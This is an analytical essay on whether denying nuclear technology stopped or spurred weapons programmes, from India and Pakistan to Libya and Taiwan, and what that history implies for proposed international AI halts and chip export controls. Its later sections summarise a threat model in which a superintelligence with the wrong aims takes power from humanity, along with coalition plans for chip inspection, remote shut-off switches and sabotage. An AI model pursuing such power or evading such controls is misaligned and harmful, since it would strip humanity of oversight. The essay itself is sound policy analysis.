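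Outsiders can't tell how much uranium all this produces. SIPRI estimates that the Yongbyon plant has at most a third of the capacity Iran's Natanz plant had in early 2025, but that estimate doesn't cover the other sites. By common rules of thumb, a plant of that size could supply two or three weapons a year. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January 2026 that the North could make enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year, according to *North Korean Sanctions are not leading to Denuclearization* (2026). If he is right, most of that material must come from plants whose capacity no outsider has measured.

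Grossi spoke more cautiously of "a few dozen warheads" when he visited Seoul in 2026, Vanguard reported. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so it can count new buildings in satellite images but not the centrifuges operating inside them.

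## What happened in other countries put under the same pressure?

People study India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea because their governments persisted. A government that drops its plans after a quiet warning attracts far less attention, and one that never starts because it expects to lose its suppliers may leave no record. The four countries therefore can't show how often technology denial works.

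Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of losing foreign supplies and aid persuades 15 of them not to try. The other five go ahead and suffer the penalties, and one of them later gives up. Someone who looks only at those five will conclude that pressure works one time in five, when it stopped 16 of the 20.

Even among governments committed to getting the bomb, failure was the usual result in the decades when suppliers were restricting nuclear trade. Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 countries whose leaders firmly decided to get the bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded. Of the ten that began later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria ended up without a bomb, and Hymans left Iran's outcome open. Denial doesn't account for all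 six failures, since Iraq lost a war and Israel bombed Syria's reactor.

### Italy and Japan ratify the treaty

India's test at first strengthened opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty elsewhere. Italy and Japan had signed the treaty but not ratified it. After the test in May 1974, an essay collection published in Italy included a call for Italian nuclear weapons, and two senior foreign ministry officials tried to delay ratification. In June 1974, Japanese Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly that ratification was under serious reconsideration.

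Both countries nevertheless ratified within about two years. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, uses declassified diplomatic records to explain why. Before the test, the United States had not pressed any country to ratify. President Nixon forbade such pressure in 1969, and in January 1972 he privately advised Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to take his time and so "keep any potential enemy concerned". Kissinger repeated the advice a year later. By 1974 Japanese opponents of the treaty were arguing that the United States didn't want Japan to join.

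India's test reversed the policy. Kissinger ordered a review five days later, and in August 1974 Fred Ikle, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed concentrating on Italy and Japan because both were close to deciding whether to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy wanted American export credit for a large expansion of nuclear power, including four new plants. The Americans mostly hinted at consequences, as when Ikle warned an Italian diplomat in January 1975 that credit and nuclear cooperation could suffer if Italy stayed out of the treaty. Canada was more direct when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome that March. His delegation said Canada would consider selling Italy uranium only after Italy had ratified.

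Italy first asked for a waiver that would let it have the inspection arrangements its fuel suppliers required without joining the treaty, but the United States and Italy's European partners refused. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy completed ratification on 2 May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that the Western countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned" deliveries on ratification. This is better evidence of Italy's motive than a public speech would be, because Moro was explaining the decision to one of his own diplomats.

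Japan took a year longer, partly because the United States sent conflicting signals. In June 1974 the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, and Japanese opponents of ratification cited this as proof that Japan could get fuel without ratifying. Their argument weakened after Congress objected and the administration demanded full-scope safeguards from both buyers. In September 1975 Kissinger told Japan that ratification would simplify American nuclear exports. The suppliers' London meeting that November alarmed Japanese industry and convinced it that future supplies depended on the treaty. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

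O'Mahoney doesn't claim that outside pressure was the only cause. Japan was also negotiating its inspection terms with the IAEA. The pressure also didn't cause every ratification in those years. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test, although other scholars credit the United States with persuading both countries.

Ratifying a treaty is also much easier than stopping a weapons program. Italy and Japan gave up the option of building a bomb, and most of their leaders had no firm plan to build one. Still, they gave up the option because they feared technology denial, and the suppliers never had to carry out the threat.

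Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear trade, found in 2009 that treaty members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civil nuclear technology. Suppliers may still have cared about membership. If the countries most afraid of losing supplies join the treaty, they never lose them, and the threat that persuaded them to join doesn't appear in the trade figures.

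### South Korea and Taiwan stop weapons work

South Korea had a nuclear weapons program to give up. President Park Chung Hee began working towards one in 1970, as the United States withdrew from Vietnam. In late 1973 his government drew up a $2 billion plan to build a nuclear weapons capability within ten years. The Americans learned of the program in November 1974 and decided to proceed slowly and in private because they feared upsetting the alliance.

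Canada pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the US Congress did, though many accounts credit Congress with the ratification. On 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, wrote that Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified. South Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend ratification, and a Canadian diplomat in Seoul learned on 26 February that President Park had decided to go ahead. Until then, according to the American ambassador to the IAEA, South Korea's diplomats in Vienna had responded to any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare". On 7 March Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a resolution to hold up an American loan for a Korean power reactor, and South Korea ratified on 23 April.

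South Korea's weapons program continued after ratification, until December 1976. In the meantime, the United States pressed South Korea and France to drop the sale of a French reprocessing plant and warned Park that the wider relationship was at risk. The program was also making little technical progress. Refusing to sell a reactor was enough to secure ratification, but stopping the weapons work took threats to the alliance on which South Korea's defence depended.

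Taiwan's history is similar but longer. Its government began exploring nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964, and Canada supplied it with a research reactor like the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in September 1976 to give up reprocessing. It secretly resumed sensitive work in the 1980s, after the United States had ended their defence treaty. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with information about the program, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it needed American fuel for its power stations and American arms against China. Its case shows that a dependent government may give in to pressure and later try again.

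Scholars disagree about how to classify Taiwan. Hymans thinks it only explored building a bomb, so he leaves it out of his 17 projects. If he had included it and dated its start to the 1970s, seven of the eleven projects begun since 1970 would have ended without a bomb.

### Libya's unopened crates

Muammar Gaddafi pursued a bomb for 33 years without getting close. From about 1997 Libya bought centrifuge equipment, and later a weapon design, from A. Q. Khan's network. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that when inspectors came to remove the equipment after 2003, they found much of it still in its original packing crates. By then Libya's main problem was that it had too few capable engineers and a ruler who interfered with the ones he had, rather than a lack of goods.

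Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that he was giving up the program, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. American sanctions were keeping investment out of Libya's oil industry, the United States had overthrown Saddam Hussein earlier that year, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Analysts still dispute whether diplomacy or fear of force mattered more. The UN imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, not over its nuclear work, so Libya is a poor test of nuclear sanctions.

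Libya is a better example of the bargaining value of a stalled program. Gaddafi traded machines he couldn't operate for relief from damaging sanctions. Denial may have helped keep the program stalled in the decades before the Khan network offered its help, but it didn't prevent the network from selling to Libya.

### Which governments never start?

Miller's article offers a general explanation for these cases. Before starting a program, leaders estimate what sanctions would do to them. Those who rely heavily on the United States for trade and protection hold back if they believe the threat. The leaders who go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail, even when the threat of sanctions has deterred others.

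Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. He dates the change to the late 1970s, by which time Congress had made sanctions credible by writing them into law. Miller finds that only insulated, inward-looking regimes still sought nuclear weapons after that. His evidence includes statistics, a new record of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs.

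The article concludes that sanctions haven't stopped programs already under way, but South Korea and Taiwan did stop. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), explains that the threat of sanctions can halt a running program if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it started. South Korea and Taiwan began before the American sanctions laws existed, so the threat could surprise them. A government that starts today knows it may face sanctions and has presumably decided to accept them. Pakistan also began early and depended on American aid, but it learned from the waivers of the 1980s that the threat wasn't serious.

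The hardest problem for this research is that countries that depend on the United States usually have its protection too. A protected country has less need of its own bomb, so its restraint may owe as much to the alliance as to fear of sanctions. Suppliers were also tightening their export rules in the same years. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald says this makes it difficult to isolate the effect of American policy. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb.

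The ratifications of 1975 and 1976 support Miller's mechanism but fit his dates less well. Italy and South Korea gave in before Congress had passed the main laws, and the decisive threat to South Korea came from Canada, which had no nuclear weapons and far less power than the United States. Evidently, a supplier can make a credible threat if it controls something the buyer badly wants.

### Easier machines, slower projects

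Miller's argument is about what governments want, while Kemp's centrifuge study, mentioned earlier, is about what they can build. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp examined the history of 21 centrifuge programs and the technology they needed, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make a 1960s centrifuge.

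Published summaries give slightly different counts. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. Both counts are about two-thirds of the programs.

But most of these countries didn't go on to build a bomb. Italy, one of Kemp's examples, developed centrifuge technology independently and had the skill to enrich uranium, but it had a lot to lose and ratified the treaty to protect its fuel supply. Italy and Sweden were also advanced industrial countries, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly a poorer country could develop centrifuges alone. Iran, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea all worked from designs or parts from Urenco or the Khan network.

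Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that Kemp still expects export controls to make nuclear programs harder by forcing states to develop the technology themselves and spend time troubleshooting. Kemp also thinks controls can hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Lisa Koch's 2019 article *Frustration and Delay* also argues that supply controls can slow programs they fail to stop. This fits Pakistan, where the American campaign against purchases was meant to use up the time of the country's few engineers.

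Hymans found that successful weapons projects launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those launched later took about 17. If the technology became easier over time, the later projects should have been faster.

Hymans blames management. Building a bomb requires thousands of scientists and technicians to solve hard problems carefully, and they do this best when their superiors leave technical decisions to them. In countries with weak institutions, a ruler can overrule the experts, and the more he wants a bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. China under Mao Zedong seems like a counterexample, since it tested a bomb nine years after deciding to build one, but Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists from politics. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, but thousands of the country's scientists and engineers,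 many of whom had trained in Western laboratories, left for jobs abroad.

Hymans argues that export bans and inspections were not the main cause of the slowdown, because both were weak until the early 1990s and projects were already slowing in the 1970s and 1980s. This is a good argument about the general rules, which had large gaps, as the history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows. It is less convincing about particular refusals, since Pakistan never got its French reprocessing plant and no government would approve the sale of a reactor to Iran in the 1980s.

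The 17-year average is also based on only three projects. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea the average falls to 11.5 years, and North Korea's total includes the eight years when it had agreed to freeze its plutonium plants. Hymans counts Pakistan's project as lasting until 1990, but the country probably had enough uranium for a weapon by 1983. His evidence that more projects failed is stronger than his evidence that the successful ones took longer.

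Other specialists praised the book but questioned its explanation. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Kampani, the historian of India's program, was not convinced that leaders' meddling caused the failures, and Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp studied whether engineers could make one kind of machine, while Hymans studied whether governments could turn such machines into a bomb. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that didn't. He adds that technical barriers make internal weaknesses worse in such countries. If he is right, denial delays a badly run program more than a well-run one. Libya's crates suggest a limit, because a country that can't use the equipment it has won't lose much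 time when suppliers refuse to sell it more.

### Does foreign help speed programs up?

Research on nuclear assistance tests the backfire claim indirectly. If countries that receive help get the bomb sooner, refusing help should normally delay them. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with Kroenig, the political scientist who described China's help to Pakistan, noted that countries rarely develop weapons programs alone and usually get help from states, firms or illicit networks. Kroenig's work concentrates on "sensitive" assistance, such as weapon designs and help with producing fissile material, because it removes the hardest steps.

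Kroenig looked at governments trying to get weapons, while many of the countries Kemp counted wanted fuel or a fallback option and were in no hurry. Kroenig's result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Kemp's finding that most countries with enrichment plants built them unaided.

Kroenig's evidence also has a selection problem, because suppliers choose which countries to help. China helped Pakistan, which had a strong motive and a serious program and might have succeeded later without China. Comparing assisted and unassisted countries therefore probably overstates how much time the help saved, but it gives no reason to think that going without help made programs faster.

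Fuhrmann argues that civil nuclear cooperation spreads knowledge and equipment that a country can use for weapons if it later faces a serious military threat. India's use of its Canadian research reactor fits this argument well. If Canada had refused that sale in the 1950s, India would have needed another source of plutonium. On this view, denial is most useful before anyone suspects the buyer, when governments have the least reason to refuse a sale.

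### Does coercion make programs grow?

The strongest statistical support for backfire comes from a study mentioned earlier. Its working-paper version, Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job*, covers states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012 and compares ten policies, from sanctions and military threats to aid and nuclear cooperation. For each year, it records whether a country expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants after facing each policy the year before.

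In the raw figures, countries expanded their plants after 16.4 percent of the years in which they faced nuclear sanctions, and after 14.4 percent of the years in which they didn't. Over the sample's 208 country-years under nuclear sanctions, that gap amounts to about four extra expansions. It nearly disappears once Petrovics accounts for the other policies and the period, leaving the estimated odds of expansion about 7 percent higher under nuclear sanctions, with a margin of error from about half the normal odds to about double. That range is too wide to support the paper's suggestion that nuclear sanctions may be worse than doing nothing, or to show that they are harmless.

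The results for force are clearer. Countries targeted in an armed dispute had 1.9 times the odds of expanding their plants the following year, and 2.8 times the odds of cutting them back, though some of the cuts may simply be damage. Nuclear cooperation agreements were associated with 1.8 times the odds of a cutback and had no clear effect on expansion.

The study has several limits as evidence about technology denial. It measures progress by changes in the number and size of plants, so it misses a shortage of parts that leaves half the machines in a plant idle, as happened in Iran. Its category of nuclear sanctions seems to cover economic penalties more than the routine refusal of export licences. The five recognised nuclear powers account for 79 of the 167 years of expansion in the paper's country list, and their decisions are weak evidence of how a state responds when suppliers cut it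 off.

The order of events is also a problem. The paper says Iran returned to nuclear work in 2005, when talks broke down and the UN imposed sanctions, but the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment. Comparing one year with the next is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it can't if suppliers see an expansion coming and act before it happens.

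Petrovics and Fuhrmann appear to disagree about civil nuclear cooperation, but both could be right. Fuhrmann worries that it gives countries the means to start or finish a weapons program, perhaps decades later. Petrovics studied countries already seeking weapons and looked for a response within a year. An offer of reactors may persuade a government to close a suspicious plant now and still leave it better able to build a bomb if its neighbours later become dangerous.

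### When did denial work?

The countries that gave way differed in several respects from the four that persisted. The table compares them as they were when serious pressure began.

| Country | Needed from the states applying pressure | Others who undercut the pressure | Stage of weapons work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Uranium, reactor fuel, credit | None of importance | No program | Ratified treaty, 1975 |
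| Japan | Reactor fuel, defence | None of importance | No program | Ratified treaty, 1976 |
| South Korea | Reactors, loans, defence | France, until 1976 | Early | Ratified treaty, 1975; ended weapons work, 1976 |
| Taiwan | Reactor fuel, arms | None for long | Early | Promised to stop, 1976; closed reactor, 1988 |
| Libya | Oil investment, normal relations | Khan network | Stalled | Gave up program, 2003 |
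| India | Fuel for one power station, some aid | Soviet Union, France | Had tested a device | Built weapons |
| Pakistan | Aid, arms | China, private firms | Leaders committed, two routes begun | Built weapons |
| Iran | Trade, later oil sales and banking | Russia, Khan network | Large plant planned | Limited enrichment, 2015 |
| North Korea | Little | China, later Russia | Plutonium reactor running | Froze plutonium, 1994; later built weapons |

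A comparison of nine countries can't establish how much each condition matters, because the conditions tended to occur together. American allies, for example, depended on the United States, faced fairly united suppliers and came under pressure early. The comparison still helps distinguish cases in which denial changed a government's mind from those in which it only slowed the engineers.

Dependence on other countries mattered most when it went beyond the nuclear program. Canada's refusal to sell one reactor got South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only the alliance with the United States was valuable enough to make President Park give up on building a bomb. India relied on American fuel for a single power station, and its large economy needed little else from its nuclear suppliers. North Korea bought almost nothing from the countries that most wanted to stop its nuclear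 program.

A buyer's dependence gives a supplier little leverage if another supplier will take over. Japanese industry changed its mind when it saw the exporting countries agreeing on rules in London. South Korea's plutonium plans depended on France and collapsed once France no longer offered a way around the United States. India, by contrast, found Soviet heavy water within weeks of losing Canada's help. Agreement is needed only among the suppliers that can provide what the buyer needs most, but it has to include all of them.

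Early pressure also has a technical advantage, because a country without fissile material needs many things that suppliers can refuse. It needs few once it has a working reactor and its own uranium. Politicians can also give up a program more easily before they have spent much money on it or made promises they would have to break in public. Libya gave up its program after 33 years, but it had achieved so little that it had almost nothing to abandon, which suggests that a program's progress matters more than its age.

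The countries that gave way got something in return. Canada went on to sell South Korea a power reactor, Italy and Japan kept their fuel, and Libya got relief from most of its sanctions. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, recommends addressing a country's demand for weapons rather than its capability, and finds that a policy's success depends most on how it affects that country's sense of security. Allies' security needs particular care because, as Michael Chase points out in reviewing Hymans's book, well-run countries such as Japan and South Korea could probably build a bomb fastest if they lost confidence in American protection.

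However, promised rewards have to be delivered. North Korea was still waiting for its reactors when the 1994 deal collapsed, and Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 while it was keeping to the limits on its nuclear program. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, for example by using government export credits and guarantees and by telling companies clearly which business has become legal. He adds that governments may sometimes have to lift sanctions imposed over other disputes, because a country has little reason to limit its nuclear program if it expects to stay under sanctions either way.

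## What would proposals for an AI halt do to states that refuse to join?

Advocates of an AI halt want governments to stop the development of more capable general AI, usually by limiting large training runs and AI chips. They fear artificial superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The fullest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence safe goals. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside an AI model, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular aim. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could permanently take power from humanity, and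 Scher and colleagues think extinction would plausibly follow. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

A halt in only some countries wouldn't last very long. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to reach superintelligence.

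In an earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider having the United States stop first and use its lead to negotiate. They also ask whether countries other than the United States and China could compete, with their own chips or by obtaining finished models from American developers.

Under the 2025 draft agreement, members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than some leading models of that year used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and put all but the smallest groups of AI chips under inspection. People could keep using existing AI.

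### Who would apply the pressure?

The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join because of the two countries' influence and their lead in AI. They think other governments would come to understand the danger, and that benefits or sanctions could persuade reluctant ones. The proposal relies heavily on this forecast. With China enforcing the rules, a holdout state would lose the kind of partner that helped Pakistan and North Korea.

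The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt, has a related draft called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft instead has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. That would give smaller countries more say, and perhaps more reason to join.

Other proposals involve different groups of states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement, probably among American allies without China, that would let members keep developing advanced AI under inspection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They rely instead on great powers' threats to sabotage one another's most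 dangerous projects. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement but some weaker states stay out.

| Proposal | Aim | Who would lead | Offer to outsiders | If pressure fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Halt | United States and China | AI chips under inspection | Force against the project |
| Belfield | Inspected development | United States and allies | Advanced chips, once compliant | Continued denial of chips |
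| Hendrycks and colleagues | Deterrence | Each great power for itself | For rival powers, less risk of sabotage | Force against the project |
| Finke | Limit on training, reviewed after five years | NATO members and China | Not specified | Members may withdraw |

### What could a holdout no longer buy?

Technology denial is the first step in the MIRI plan. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state outside the agreement. Even a member would need American and Chinese consent to buy chipmaking equipment, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave.

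The restrictions go well beyond AI chips, since members would need authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in modern smartphones. If officials rarely gave permission, this could resemble the broad trade bans on North Korea more than the suppliers' first nuclear lists. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, roughly one in 400,000 chips.

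Both plans have leverage because so few companies make these goods. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Belfield, many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59.

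Belfield adds that countries can't usefully stockpile advanced chips, since newer ones soon make them obsolete. That argument is weaker under a halt. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would restrict research into faster chips, so a holdout's old chips would fall behind more slowly, though they would still wear out.

Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips a holdout needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group the draft would leave uninspected, would take two years to reach the banned level of training. After three more years of progress at the past rate, they could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. A holdout wouldn't be bound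 by those restrictions, but it would have to make the progress largely by itself, and the past rate reflects work by researchers around the world.

Under the MIRI draft, states that refuse to join could still use AI by renting inspected computers in member countries over the internet, though the coalition could also cut off this access to increase pressure on them.

### What would a state get for joining?

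The main benefit of membership would be permission to own and make AI chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues compare this to IAEA safeguards on civilian nuclear plants. They also suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Members could seek exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Part of this offer is relief from a threat that the agreement creates. Only members would be assured that they could keep their chips without other members attacking them. A country with few chips and no plans for large training runs would care more about the promised access and security than about this protection.

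Taiwan would need a different arrangement because of its disputed status. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest it could follow the AI rules in a similar way. The same method might suit a government willing to comply but reluctant to sign.

Belfield proposes the clearest offer to holdouts. A country that brought its AI rules up to the agreed standard could buy advanced chips again, and even China would have a way to get American restrictions loosened. Belfield concedes that critics might call the agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many AI chips, might resent losing access.

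Hendrycks and colleagues offer rival great powers a way to reduce the risk of sabotage. A government could admit inspectors to show that a data centre was running ordinary AI services rather than training something dangerous. Terrorists and "small pariah states" would face export licences, inspections and chips that switch themselves off in the wrong country. The discussion of those controls offers nothing to the states denied the chips.

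### From sanctions to force

If a holdout kept developing AI, the coalition in MIRI's draft would begin with diplomacy, then turn to trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to seizing chips or destroying them by military force. In an emergency, they could skip the earlier steps.

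A member could act only on credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow the government.

These limits leave members a lot of discretion. A member could act alone, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Because council decisions need consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A holdout that trained a large model for commercial reasons would therefore fall under the same rule as one that wanted a weapon, and it would have no treaty right to cite, as Iran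 could for uranium enrichment.

Members would promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation, but a target state that had never joined would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these actions are harmful and risk escalation, but argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar progression from spying through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, but with great powers as the main targets. They want each side to make clear in advance what it would do, so that a limited attack doesn't start a war. Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would be stable, because governments would need to see into one another's projects and be able to disrupt them, and both could become harder. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a negotiated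 halt. The low rating assumes that countries agree to the halt, so it is a poor guide to the danger of forcing one on a state that refuses.

### One failure would be too many

All these proposals draw on nuclear history. MIRI's draft cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for its export bans, and the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents for its stronger measures. Scher and colleagues write that precedents show such measures are politically possible, not that they will be effective.

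Proposals for an AI halt also set a stricter standard than the nuclear rules have met. According to a note in the draft of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel got weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The note compares the danger of even one superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A policy that stopped most countries could therefore be considered successful at limiting nuclear weapons but inadequate for AI.

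If ten holdouts could each build a superintelligence, and the coalition had a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of stopping all ten. At 99 percent each, it would have about a 90 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advocates want nearly every capable state to join the agreement and want force held in reserve for the rest.

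North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also influenced MIRI's rules for leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea's nuclear program. Under their draft, a departing state would have to give a year's notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its main AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence could refuse, so they mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

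Hendrycks and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They think China might likewise guard its AI chips to keep them from terrorists and pariah states, because rivals can share an interest in denying a technology to others.

### Would pressure make a holdout hurry?

Of these proposals, Belfield's deals most directly with backfire. Belfield accepts that withholding chips encourages smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and domestic chip industries, but replies that American export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling has been relatively limited, and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. Belfield argues reasonably that the Secure Chips Agreement would add little to an existing problem. But the argument concerns what countries can make, and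 a government's resolve could increase long before its factories could produce the chips it needs.

Scher and colleagues are more concerned with "breakout", a dash to build superintelligence before others can intervene. They would let the council cap chip production so that no member could stockpile enough for a quick dash. They also consider the objection that their plan leaves too many chips. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent a dash. In their commentary on export bans, force and withdrawal, they don't discuss whether those threats might lead a holdout to put more money and people into its program.

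Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to react to a threat, and warn that an American crash program to build superintelligence would provoke China into hostile countermeasures. They also consider whether fear of attack would drive AI projects underground, as it did some of Iran's enrichment. They think this would be impractical, because a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build and push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. By that reasoning, a government that buried its project to protect it would slow it down.

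Finke plans for the possibility that a holdout catches up, whatever the reason. Finke expects members to press other states to sign, but doesn't assume they can prevent or predict a holdout's chip purchases. Companies have built a leading AI data centre in as little as four months, so Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice and resume development in time to stay ahead. If no holdout had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

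A holdout's speed therefore matters even if it never builds a superintelligence. If a weaker state acquired enough chips to alarm one of the great powers, that power could leave the halt, and the other might then restart its own program too.

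## Would a state coerced into an AI halt respond as these four did?

Nuclear history is a guide to an AI halt only to the extent that refusing to sell AI chips resembles refusing to sell reactors and centrifuges. Some of the differences would make denial more effective, and others less.

### Scarce chips and easily copied models

Denial should be more effective against AI hardware. Kemp found that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge with ordinary machine tools. But only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, and even China, with its huge electronics industry, can't make the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, thinks China probably won't be able to make them until after 2030.

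Knowledge is much harder to deny. Each country has to make its own fissile material or persuade someone to supply it, but anyone can copy a finished AI model, because it consists of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Some companies publish their weights. The Chinese company Moonshot promised to release those of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, and did so. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model went on sale twelve days earlier, one index of test scores ranked it behind only one other model. A halt couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, so a holdout state would start from a recent model.

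In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University security researcher Muhammad Amir concludes that governments can copy the nuclear rules but not the leverage behind them, because AI depends on data, methods and talent spread across the world economy. He gives an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company noted that others could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Belfield focuses on chips and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, but concedes that the case for controlling them would weaken if better methods greatly reduced the number needed.

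A secret AI project could be easier or harder to find than a secret enrichment plant, depending on its size. Belfield expected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a project that large. But the limit in MIRI's draft agreement is far lower. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it in about three months, and they would fit in one room. Denial therefore works better against a state trying to overtake the world's best models than against one that quietly goes a little over the limit.

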